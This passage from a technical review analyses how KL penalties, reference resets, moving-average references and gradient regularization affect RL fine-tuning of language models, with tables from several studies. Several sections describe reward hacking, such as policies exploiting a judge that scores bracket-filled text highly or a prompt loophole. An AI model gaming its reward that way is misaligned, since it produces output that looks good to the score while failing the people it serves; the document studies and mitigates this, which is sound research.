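Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and K2 models reach a similar effect by another route. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each round fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the latest one to the rewards, using a squared loss. The closed-form solution explains why this is also a reset. If $\pi_t$ is the latest policy, taking logarithms of the exact optimum for that round gives

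$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z_t(x).$$

One can therefore look for the optimum by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(r(x,y) - b(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right],$$

where the baseline $b(x)$ is an estimate of $\beta \log Z_t(x)$. If the estimate is exact, the loss is zero at $\pi^*$. Each response then has its own target, so training can make several updates on one batch without reweighting it as the policy changes. For the next round, the policy just trained becomes the new $\pi_t$.

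The mean reward of the sampled responses is a simple baseline, and it is never higher than the exact baseline, $\beta \log Z_t(x)$. For a question that the latest policy answers correctly half the time, with one point for a right answer, the mean is 0.50, while the exact baseline is 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 at $\beta = 0.1$. When the baseline is too low, the target probabilities sum to more than one, so the fitted policy cannot match them all exactly. A strong penalty in each round keeps the gap between the two baselines small.

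At the start of a round, the log-ratio is zero for every response, so the first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. It raises the probability of responses that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of the others. The regularizing part of the loss takes effect from the second update.

### Training without a KL penalty

Other developers have removed the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo among the models trained without it on tasks with verifiable rewards. They say developers do this because the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and because removing it lets the model move further from its starting point. *Scaling Up RL* cites a related argument from several reasoning projects, that a model learning long chains of thought will naturally diverge from its starting point.

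NVIDIA's developers reply that this applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model already reasoned coherently, and they found that a small penalty helped keep training stable and output varied. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an exception, since it started from a base model but kept a penalty, with resets. In NVIDIA's ablation, output variety dropped sharply early in training without a penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the problem, but so did a clipping rule that lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, without any KL term. A developer concerned only with early loss of variety could therefore use that rule instead of the penalty.

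Resetting very frequently is almost the same as having no penalty. If the policy moves steadily, halving the interval between resets halves the average pull toward the reference. If the code copies the policy before every update, the gradient of the penalty is always zero and $\beta$ has no effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with $\beta = 0$ the objective doesn't depend on the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reward doesn't test. A policy that solves every problem in one stilted way then scores as well as one that keeps the base model's range of solutions.

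A frequently reset penalty can still limit how much the policy changes on one batch of samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example from models trained from scratch, with no separate reference model. Its GRPO baseline made several passes over each batch, with a penalty of 0.04 toward the policy that had generated that batch. Without the penalty, training collapsed and the error rose on tasks that gave a sparse reward only at the end. Because the reference moved with every batch, the penalty could stabilize individual updates but did not limit long-run drift.

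### Rewards checked by rules and rewards given by a model

Most of the evidence for long training with resets, and for dropping the penalty, comes from rule-based rewards. When a program compares the final answer with a known solution, the proxy reward is close to the gold reward for correctness, so moving further from $\pi_0$ carries less risk of exploiting errors in the score. R1-Zero and NVIDIA's model show that RL with resets can keep improving a model for a long time under these conditions, but they provide little evidence about overoptimization of a learned reward model.

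Ackermann and colleagues show how much the source of the reward can matter. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from either a rule-based check or a language model judge, which was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems, with the penalty measured from the initial policy.

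| Model and source of reward | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When rules scored the responses, dropping the penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model. When the judge scored them, the larger model trained without the penalty ended far below its starting accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues observed that the judge gave high scores to responses full of brackets and invented HTML tags. The difference for the smaller model was within the spread between random seeds. Only the 0.5-billion-parameter results average several runs, so the size of the larger model's drop in accuracy is uncertain.

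Rule-based rewards don't remove every problem either. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained without a penalty. After step 250, its accuracy kept rising on the easiest questions, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but fell on the hardest, from 15.2% to 14.3%. The changes are small, but they show that average accuracy can hide losses on part of the task.

DeepSeek's developers apparently did not rely on resets to make a learned reward safe. They write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because such models are prone to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the score, during large-scale RL. They did want to train the final R1 model on human preferences, such as helpfulness, so they added rewards from learned models in a second RL stage. They used those rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because they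 had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. If that stage kept the interval of 400 steps between resets, the reference was reset only once while those rewards were in use.

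## Testing resets against a retuned fixed penalty

Long reasoning runs provide little evidence about overoptimization, because their reward comes from a program that checks answers and is rarely wrong. Ackermann and colleagues instead tested resets with a learned, flawed reward model and compared them with fixed references at several penalty strengths. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on whether resets do more than weaken the penalty.

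### Summarization with a known gold reward

The task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, starting from four Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human summaries. Skywork, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, was used in place of human judges. It labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries written by the SFT model, and a proxy reward model, initialized from the SFT model, was trained on those labels. The win rate is the share of posts for which Skywork scored the policy's summary above the one in the dataset.

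Training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, with eight summaries sampled per post and one update per batch. In the runs with resets, the code copied the policy into the reference every 200 steps.

| Model | After SFT | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
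| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Resets gave large gains for three models and none for the fourth. With resets, the smaller Pythia model scored higher than the larger one, so differences of a few points in this table may not mean much.

A fair test needs a well-chosen $\beta$ both with a fixed reference and with resets. For the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried six values with a fixed reference, from 0.03 to 0.08, and five with resets, from 0.2 to 0.4. For the larger one, they tried four values with a fixed reference, from 0.04 to 0.10, and four with resets, from 0.25 to 0.4. These ranges are well matched, since six exactly solved rounds at 0.2 to 0.4 have effective penalties between 0.033 and 0.067, within the range searched for the smaller model's fixed reference. If resets only weakened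 the penalty, one of the fixed runs should have come close to the reset result. The appendix lists no search ranges for the Qwen models on this task.

Ackermann and colleagues also plot gold reward against drift for the smaller Pythia model. None of the six fixed values of $\beta$ they tried matched the runs with resets. They extend this in the caption to "all possible weights" of the penalty, which six values can't establish, but their search did cover the values identified by the theory.

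The two runs mentioned earlier used $\beta = 0.06$ with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.3$ with resets. They reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets reached a clearly higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues expected the proxy rewards to match after 1,200 steps. But six rounds are complete at that point, so the effective penalty is 0.05 and the match should come at step 1,000. This discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result.

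The most informative control keeps the reference at $\pi_0$ and lowers the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round reaches its optimum, this schedule passes through the same policies as the resets. It did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than the resets. Some of the resets' benefit therefore seems to come from starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it, which doesn't require moving the reference.

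### An earlier test with PPO

Three of the same researchers, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, had already run a smaller version of this test in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That paper is mainly about retraining the reward model. Its method reweights the old preference labels so that the reward model becomes more accurate on the kind of text the current policy writes. Because the corrected model should be reliable near the current policy, the researchers moved the reference there too. They tested the two changes separately to see how much each contributed, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and again TL;DR and Skywork.

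| Training method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed reference | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO, value function and optimizer state cleared | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO, reference moved, same reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

The second row provides a control that NVIDIA's reasoning runs lacked, because every reset in those runs also cleared the optimizer's state. Here, clearing that state and the value function (PPO's estimate of expected reward) gained only 0.4 points, while moving the reference gained 7.9 with the original, uncorrected reward model. At least in this setting, clearing the optimizer's state explains little of the benefit of a reset.

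Each of these rows is a single run. In the main results, PPO's win rate on the same task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds, so the 7.9-point gap is probably real, and the 15.9-point gap in the later GRPO study is even more likely to be. The choice of $\beta$ is a bigger problem. All the runs in the table used 0.05, but a separate sweep found that plain PPO reached a higher gold score at 0.03, so a weaker penalty may have closed part of the 7.9-point gap. The sweep compared PPO only with the full method, which stayed ahead at every $\beta$. It included no runs that moved the reference alone, which the later study added.

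The full method also shows that a performance ceiling did not cause the tie for the largest Qwen model, where resets got no higher than 82%. With a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size on the same task, the full method reached 89.6%, compared with 80.5% for PPO.

### Why the schedule and the resets should have tied

The result for the schedule is stranger than it first appears. Suppose all rounds before round $k$ were solved exactly. Then $\log \pi_{k-1}$ equals $\log \pi_0 + (k-1)r/\beta$ up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the objective of round $k$ gives

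$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{k-1}) = k\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

The bracket on the right is the schedule's objective, so resets optimize the same function multiplied by $k$. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, and at any given policy their gradients differ only by that factor. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each gradient by its recent size, so the factor has little effect. With exact gradients, the two runs should take almost the same steps.

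The gap must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. One possible source is the error left by rounds that stopped short of their optimum, since a reset builds that error into the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to the penalty holding the policy near a good region found in the previous round, which a schedule tied to $\pi_0$ doesn't do. By the calculation above, this can matter only to the extent that the region differs from an exponential tilt of $\pi_0$.

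*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines fixed anchors when the checker accepts some wrong answers. In one experiment, raising the penalty to 0.3 cut average accuracy over ten seeds from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty ties the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. The same reasoning applies after a reset, with the policy's mix at that point replacing the base model's.

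Sampling noise is another possible explanation, which Ackermann and colleagues don't discuss. At the beginning of round $k$, the expected gradient under resets is $k$ times as large as under the schedule, because the penalty doesn't oppose the reward immediately after a reset. The noise comes mainly from the reward term, which is the same in both. By the sixth round, the schedule has about a sixth of the signal for similar noise. Noisy steps add drift without adding reward, so a scheduled run could end below the frontier for this reason alone. If so, the benefit of resets would be real but would have little to do with the reward model's accuracy, and larger batches might provide the same benefit.

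The identity is also only approximate in these runs because of how GRPO estimates the penalty. The approximation is worst for the schedule, whose reference is furthest away.

### The argument from flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shape of the reward around the final policy. A maximum is sharp if small changes to the weights make the reward drop steeply, and flat if they barely affect it. They claim that reward hacking tends to exploit sharp maxima, such as one odd arrangement of brackets that a judge happens to score highly, and that training which settles on flat maxima keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate.

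Gradient descent in finite steps is known to behave as if it included a small penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which favours flat regions. This effect, called implicit gradient regularization, matters mostly late in training, once the reward has levelled off, which is why each round runs for so long.

The next step goes from weights to responses. Here the theory replaces text with points in a continuous space, and assumes that the policy picks a mean point and adds Gaussian noise $Z$ of fixed covariance. The weights must be able to shift the mean in any direction. Suppose that shifting it by up to a distance $D$ lowers the expected proxy reward by at most $h$. Suppose also that the proxy is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Then the slope of the proxy at the mean response is at most

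$$G = \frac{h}{D} + \frac{M D}{2} + M\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Two responses form a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Because the slope is limited near the mean, at least one of them must lie further from the mean than $\rho = (K/\delta - G)/M$. The probability of sampling a sharp pair is therefore at most $2P(\|Z\| > \rho)$. A flatter maximum has a smaller $h/D$, which increases $\rho$ and lowers this bound.

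The last step says why sharp pairs are a bad sign. It assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Two responses within $\delta$ then differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward, and a proxy that separates them by more than $K > L\delta$ must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues measure the error with the Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that reward-model training minimizes, and prove that

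$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and one in ten pairs sharp, the excess is at least 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

The inequalities don't show that flat maxima are accurate. Flatness puts an upper limit on the number of sharp pairs, and sharp pairs put a lower limit on the error, so having few sharp pairs removes only one source of error. A proxy that slightly prefers longer summaries everywhere has no sharp pairs but can still be wrong about most comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour flat but incorrect maxima, and that watching the gradient could then be misleading. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise notes that the gradient measures how sensitive the expected reward is to the weights, not whether the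 rewarded answers are correct.

The assumptions also fit text poorly. Responses are discrete, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them. The true reward is not Lipschitz if distance is the number of changed words, since deleting a "not" can make a faithful summary false. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a space that represents meaning, such as the model's own hidden states. They concede that even this may fail for mathematics, where only one answer is right. The theory is best read as a reason to look for a link between flatness and accuracy, but the experiments have to establish that link.

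### What the training curves show

To look for the link, they tracked the size of the gradient and sharpness in a run of the smaller Pythia model with resets. They defined sharpness as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the weights. They also sampled summaries from the current policy, had Skywork label them, and computed the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on those labels. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had settled, the gradient, sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell, so the proxy was more accurate at the start of the next round than when its error had peaked.

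The gradient is the weakest part of this evidence because it would shrink and jump even if flatness had no effect on the reward model. At the optimum of a round, the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's, so the total gradient shrinks as training approaches any optimum, sharp or flat. Removing the penalty ends this cancellation, which makes the total gradient jump.

Sharpness and the proxy's loss are better evidence, but the loss depends on the proxy's confidence as well as its ranking. If the proxy scores the worse of two summaries three points higher than the better one, the loss for that pair is 3.05. If the gap is half a point, the loss is 0.97. A policy whose samples move closer together in proxy score can therefore lower the loss without the proxy ranking any pair better. The share of pairs ranked correctly would show whether the ranking had improved.

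The curves also come only from a run with resets. Showing that resets find flatter regions than a fixed reference would require the same measurements on fixed-reference runs at the same proxy reward. The closest comparison in the paper plots gold reward against the proxy's loss for both methods, and gold reward is higher with resets at the same loss. This fits the flatness account if resets let the policy improve further before the proxy degrades, but it could equally mean that something other than the proxy's accuracy produces the gain.

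The conference record still uses the paper's earlier title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and its abstract says that resets "implicitly use GR" (gradient regularization) to find flatter regions. The later version changes "Prevents" to "Mitigates" in the title, and its abstract claims only that resets find such regions.

As the theory predicts, longer rounds gave more gold reward for the same drift in runs of 1,500 steps each. Leaving 400 steps between resets required too many resources, so 200 became the default. But when the run length is fixed, longer rounds also mean fewer rounds, each of which comes closer to its optimum. The improvement could therefore come from better convergence as easily as from flatness.

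### Regularizing the gradient directly

If flatness is what makes resets work, penalizing the gradient explicitly should work at least as well. Ackermann and colleagues developed such a method, which needs no reference policy. For each batch it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $g$, and computes the gradient $g'$ there. It then restores the weights and updates them with

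$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g' - g),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The difference between the gradients shows how quickly the slope changes in its own direction, so the added term steers training away from places where the slope gets steeper. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, which keeps the extra cost low.

The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for a chatbot. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference data and judged how often the final models' responses beat the dataset's own.

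| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets do not show the large advantage here that they had on TL;DR. They were half a point ahead at the smallest size, half a point behind at the middle one and 3.6 points behind at the largest. Gradient regularization came first at every size.

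For the middle size, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, each time with a new SFT model, new preference data and a new reward model. The column above shows the second run.

| Method, 1.5 billion parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
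| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

On average, resets and a fixed reference tied. Results varied far more between pipelines than between methods, and the quality of the reward model seems to matter most. Ackermann and colleagues report that resets beat gradient regularization only with the most accurate reward model, which must be the one in the third run. That is also the only run where resets beat the fixed reference. With the two weaker reward models, they did worse.

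A method that protects against a faulty reward model should show the opposite pattern. The pattern here looks more like the effect of a weaker penalty, which lets the policy move further from the reference and helps when the reward can be trusted. Three runs are too few to establish this, but the result should worry anyone who wants to use resets to prevent overoptimization.

The setup may also have hidden some of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. This catches a policy near its peak, so the comparison misses the benefit of a method that only delays a later decline. The runs were also short, with the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models training for at most 500 steps, enough for two resets at the usual interval.

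Gradient regularization also did well on GSM8K with the small judge model that was easy to exploit. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.0% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 67.8%, which is 16.8 and 12.3 points more than with a KL penalty. With rule-based rewards, it led by smaller margins. But Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the penalty strength for these experiments, and they didn't test resets.

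One appendix result is harder to reconcile with the idea that flatness explains the gain from resets. They tried gradient regularization on TL;DR with the smaller Pythia model, where resets had gained 15.9 points. With the standard version of the method, the best of four strengths gave 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. These were single runs meant to compare design choices, perhaps shorter than the main ones, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable. But if flatness explained the gain from resets on this task, pursuing flatness directly should have recovered much more of that gain. On AlpacaFarm the order is reversed, which suggests that resets and gradient regularization work for different reasons.

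In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an independent group, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested explicit gradient regularization in a harsher setting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole, and measured true reward with the loophole removed. Under ordinary RL, true reward peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With gradient regularization, it was 0.39 after one pass and also zero after two. A loophole that works in every prompt may be the kind of broad, flat but wrong maximum that the theory doesn't exclude. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they didn't test resets.

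### Loss of coverage as a rival explanation

Huang and colleagues explain why resets help even when the reward has no errors. They focus on coverage, the probability that the policy still gives to the best responses, which policy gradients can reduce even while the expected reward rises. Suppose a prompt has a poor response, a decent one and a best one, with rewards 0, 0.9 and 1 and probabilities 25%, 70% and 5%. The gradient for each response's logit, the unnormalized log-probability that training adjusts, is the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward, or p × (r − 0.68). This is 0.154 for the decent response but only 0.016 for the best one, because the policy rarely produces it. After normalization, the best response becomes less likely.

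Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this spiral is severe. Although the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response and the gradients are exact, the number of steps needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the highest reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the spiral only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, which keeps the policy close to a reference that still has good coverage.

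This account predicts that resets reach a high proxy reward in fewer steps. That fits the stalled reasoning runs better than the TL;DR experiment, where proxy reward was about the same with and without resets and only the gold reward differed. The account also gives no reason to expect better true quality when the top-scoring response is overrated. It may explain why the schedule beat a constant $\beta$, since the schedule also starts with a strong penalty and relaxes it later.

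### What a decisive comparison would hold equal

The TL;DR gains are too large to dismiss, but details of the training leave room for doubt. Ackermann and colleagues say resets need many more gradient steps, and they don't say whether the fixed-reference runs in the main table trained for as long. They also don't report how many seeds that table used or how they chose its checkpoints. The repeated pipelines were all on AlpacaFarm, where the advantage disappeared. No other group appears to have repeated the gold-reward comparison, and both existing tests used the same dataset and gold model.

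A decisive test would start every method from the same SFT and reward models and give each the same number of samples, gradient steps and values of $\beta$ to try. It would choose checkpoints without using the gold reward, as a developer would have to. It would also repeat the pipeline several times, because new reward models changed the AlpacaFarm results more than the choice of method did. Finally, it would plot gold reward against both drift and proxy reward for the whole run, including any decline after the peak.

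The comparison also needs the schedule that lowers $\beta$ to $\beta/i$, with batches large enough to rule out sampling noise. In the sixth round, the signal would be one-sixth as strong, so the batch would have to be about 36 times as large, because noise falls with the square root of the batch size. If the schedule then matched the resets, moving the reference would be a way to get a less noisy gradient without the larger batches. If it didn't, the most likely source of the gain would be the errors that a reset builds into the reference, and measuring sharpness and ranking accuracy in both runs could show whether flatness contributes.

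## A reference that follows the policy as a moving average

A reference reset leaves the reference unchanged for hundreds of steps and then moves it all at once. An exponential moving average (EMA) spreads the movement over many small updates:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's weights, and $m$ is the share of the old average kept at each update. With $m = 1$ the reference is fixed, and with $m = 0$ every update copies the policy. At $m = 0.99$, each update closes one hundredth of the gap between the reference and the policy, so the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The initial weights still make up 37% of the average after the first 100 updates.

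Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the value of actions, has long used such a slow copy, called a target network, to keep its training targets from shifting with every update. In language models, offline preference methods use the same rule, called a soft update, and a method called Elastic Reset keeps a moving average and resets the policy itself to that average. Using the average as the reference in RL needs no extra memory, because training with a KL penalty already stores a reference model.

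### How the lag settles

Zhang and Ba (2026) analyse the lag between the policy and its average, $\delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref},t}$, in *EMA Policy Gradient*. When the lag is small, the KL divergence between the two models is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Each eigenvector of $F$ has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, also called the curvature in that direction. When the curvature is high, a small change in the weights along that direction alters the output a lot.

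Let $a$ be the learning rate and $g$ the gradient of the reward along one of these directions. The penalty pulls the policy back in proportion to the lag, so one training step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + a g - a\beta\lambda\,\delta_t.$$

The reference's own update shrinks the old lag to $m\,\delta_t$. Adding the policy's new step gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = (m - a\beta\lambda)\,\delta_t + a g.$$

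Any disturbance to the lag is therefore multiplied by $m - a\beta\lambda$ at each step, and it dies out only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor can't exceed $m$, so the only danger is at the lower end. Training is stable if

$$a\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1 + m,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. If $a\beta\lambda$ lies between $m$ and $1+m$, the factor is negative and the lag oscillates, changing sign at every step while it settles. At $m = 0.99$ and $a\beta\lambda = 1.5$, for example, a disturbance flips sign and roughly halves each time.

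By the same formula, training with a fixed reference is stable up to $a\beta\lambda_{\max} = 2$. A moving average slightly narrows this range, so it does not protect against a learning rate or penalty that is too large.

### Steady speed and unlimited drift

If the gradient and the curvature stay constant, the lag settles at $\delta_* = a g/(1 - m + a\beta\lambda)$. Substituting this into the policy's training step gives its steady speed:

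$$v = a g\,\frac{1-m}{1-m+a\beta\lambda}.$$

Without a penalty the speed would be $a g$, and the fraction is the share of that speed that remains under the penalty. With $1 - m = 0.01$, a direction with $a\beta\lambda = 0.01$ moves at half the unpenalized speed, one with $a\beta\lambda = 0.09$ moves at a tenth of that speed, and one with $a\beta\lambda = 0.0001$ hardly slows down.

With a fixed reference, $m = 1$ and the steady speed is zero. The policy stops at a distance of $g/(\beta\lambda)$ from its starting point, where the penalty balances the reward. With any $m$ below one, the reference keeps following the policy, and the balance point moves with it. A moving average therefore slows movement in the sensitive directions but sets no limit on total drift. In a real run, the gradient usually shrinks as the reward levels off, and this limits the drift rather than the penalty.

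As with resets, the logged KL doesn't show the policy's growing drift from $\pi_0$, because the reference stays a constant $v/(1-m)$ behind the policy. After 1,000 steps with $1 - m = 0.01$, the policy is about ten times as far from $\pi_0$ as from its reference, and its KL from $\pi_0$ is roughly 100 times the logged KL.

The formula also shows how a moving average could change the path of training. Where $a\beta\lambda$ is much larger than $1-m$, the speed is close to

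$$v \approx \frac{1-m}{\beta}\cdot\frac{g}{\lambda}.$$

The learning rate no longer appears. The ratio $g/\lambda$ is the natural gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest for a given amount of KL. In a sufficiently flexible model, an exponential tilt moves the policy in this same direction. The policy therefore follows the tilt in sensitive directions and the ordinary gradient in insensitive ones. Since the tilts form the frontier for proxy reward, an EMA reference may bring a run closer to that frontier than training without a penalty.

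### The growth of the tilt

The factor $(1-m)/\beta$ reappears when each round is solved exactly. Write $w = 1-m$ for the mixing weight, and suppose that after each round the new reference is a blend of the old reference and the new policy in their log-probabilities. If the reference is an exponential tilt of size $s$, the exact solution for the round is a tilt of size $s + 1/\beta$. The blend then has a tilt of

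$$(1-w)\,s + w\left(s + \frac{1}{\beta}\right) = s + \frac{w}{\beta}.$$

The reference's tilt thus grows by $w/\beta$ each round. The policy is one full round ahead, so after $k$ rounds its effective penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{1+(k-1)\,w}.$$

With $w = 1$, this equals the $\beta/k$ of repeated resets. With $w = 0.01$, halving the effective penalty takes 101 rounds instead of two. Apart from the pace, the result is the same as with exactly solved resets.

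Practical methods average weights, which only approximates averaging log-probabilities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note this in a study of image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. They reach the same conclusion qualitatively: averaging slows the growth of the tilt, but the tilt still tends to accumulate without a separate penalty toward the initial model.

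### Reasoning and search with an EMA reference

Zhang and Ba tested the idea with EMA-PG, a version of GRPO that uses an EMA reference and a new way of calculating the KL penalty. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO with a fixed reference. The average over six benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. Zhang and Ba credit these results to both changes in the abstract, but to the EMA reference in their discussion of the experiments.

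The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct also increased. RL on reasoning problems often lowers this chance while raising the accuracy of single attempts, because the model stops producing its less common solutions. The increase therefore fits Huang and colleagues' account that a moving reference helps by preserving coverage of good responses.

A second experiment separates the two changes more clearly. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model to answer questions using a search engine and evaluated it on seven datasets. Two of them, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, require combining facts from several documents.

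| Training method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 29.7% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| EMA reference, GRPO's KL estimate | 34.5% | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| EMA reference, Top-k reverse KL | 36.0% | 32.5% | 36.4% |
| EMA reference, Top-k reverse KL, extra term | 45.6% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| EMA reference, Top-k forward KL | 45.8% | 40.5% | 42.3% |

The gain on HotpotQA, from 29.7% to 45.8%, comes mostly from the new KL calculation. The EMA reference alone accounts for 4.8 of those 16.1 points, and for 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained on average. It made almost no difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

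GRPO estimates the KL at each position from the one token sampled by the policy. The Top-k method calculates it exactly over the $k$ most likely tokens and uses sampling only for the rest. Reverse KL is the divergence in the usual objective, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and forward KL swaps the two models. GRPO's estimate already has the gradient of the forward KL, so the second and last rows both use that gradient but calculate it differently. The last row also uses half the learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-6}$.

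More exact calculation explains only part of the large gain, much of which may come from preventing the policy from narrowing too early. Top-k reverse KL gained only 1.6 points on average until Zhang and Ba added a term that shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others. The term made little difference with forward KL, which kept the output more varied than reverse KL did for most of training.

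The EMA reference still helps with the Top-k penalty, which is the better estimator. Of the values of $m$ tested, 0.99 worked best, and it outperformed a fixed reference with both forward KL and the extended version of reverse KL.

The size of the penalty's gradient also depends on whether the penalty is sequence-level or token-level. A sequence-level penalty weights each token's gradient by the log-ratios between policy and reference for that token and all later ones. In a response of several thousand tokens, this weight can become very large and noisy for early tokens. A token-level penalty, as in GRPO and EMA-PG, uses only the token's own log-ratio. Its gradient avoids this problem by ignoring how an early choice leads to text on which the two models disagree more, so it no longer follows the objective $J$ exactly.

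Zhang and Ba consider the token-level penalty essential for reasoning. Their evidence is that WARP, a weight-averaging method that combines an EMA reference with a sequence-level penalty, averaged only 10.6% on the search tasks. But WARP differs from EMA-PG in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Switching EMA-PG from a token-level to a sequence-level penalty, with nothing else changed, would be a cleaner test.

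The experiments don't show whether the EMA reference did more than weaken the penalty. Every run used $\beta = 0.001$, and Zhang and Ba report no fixed-reference runs with a smaller positive $\beta$. They found that some penalty was necessary to keep training from collapsing, so removing it would not have been a substitute for the EMA reference. The reward came from checking answers, and they don't plot it against drift.

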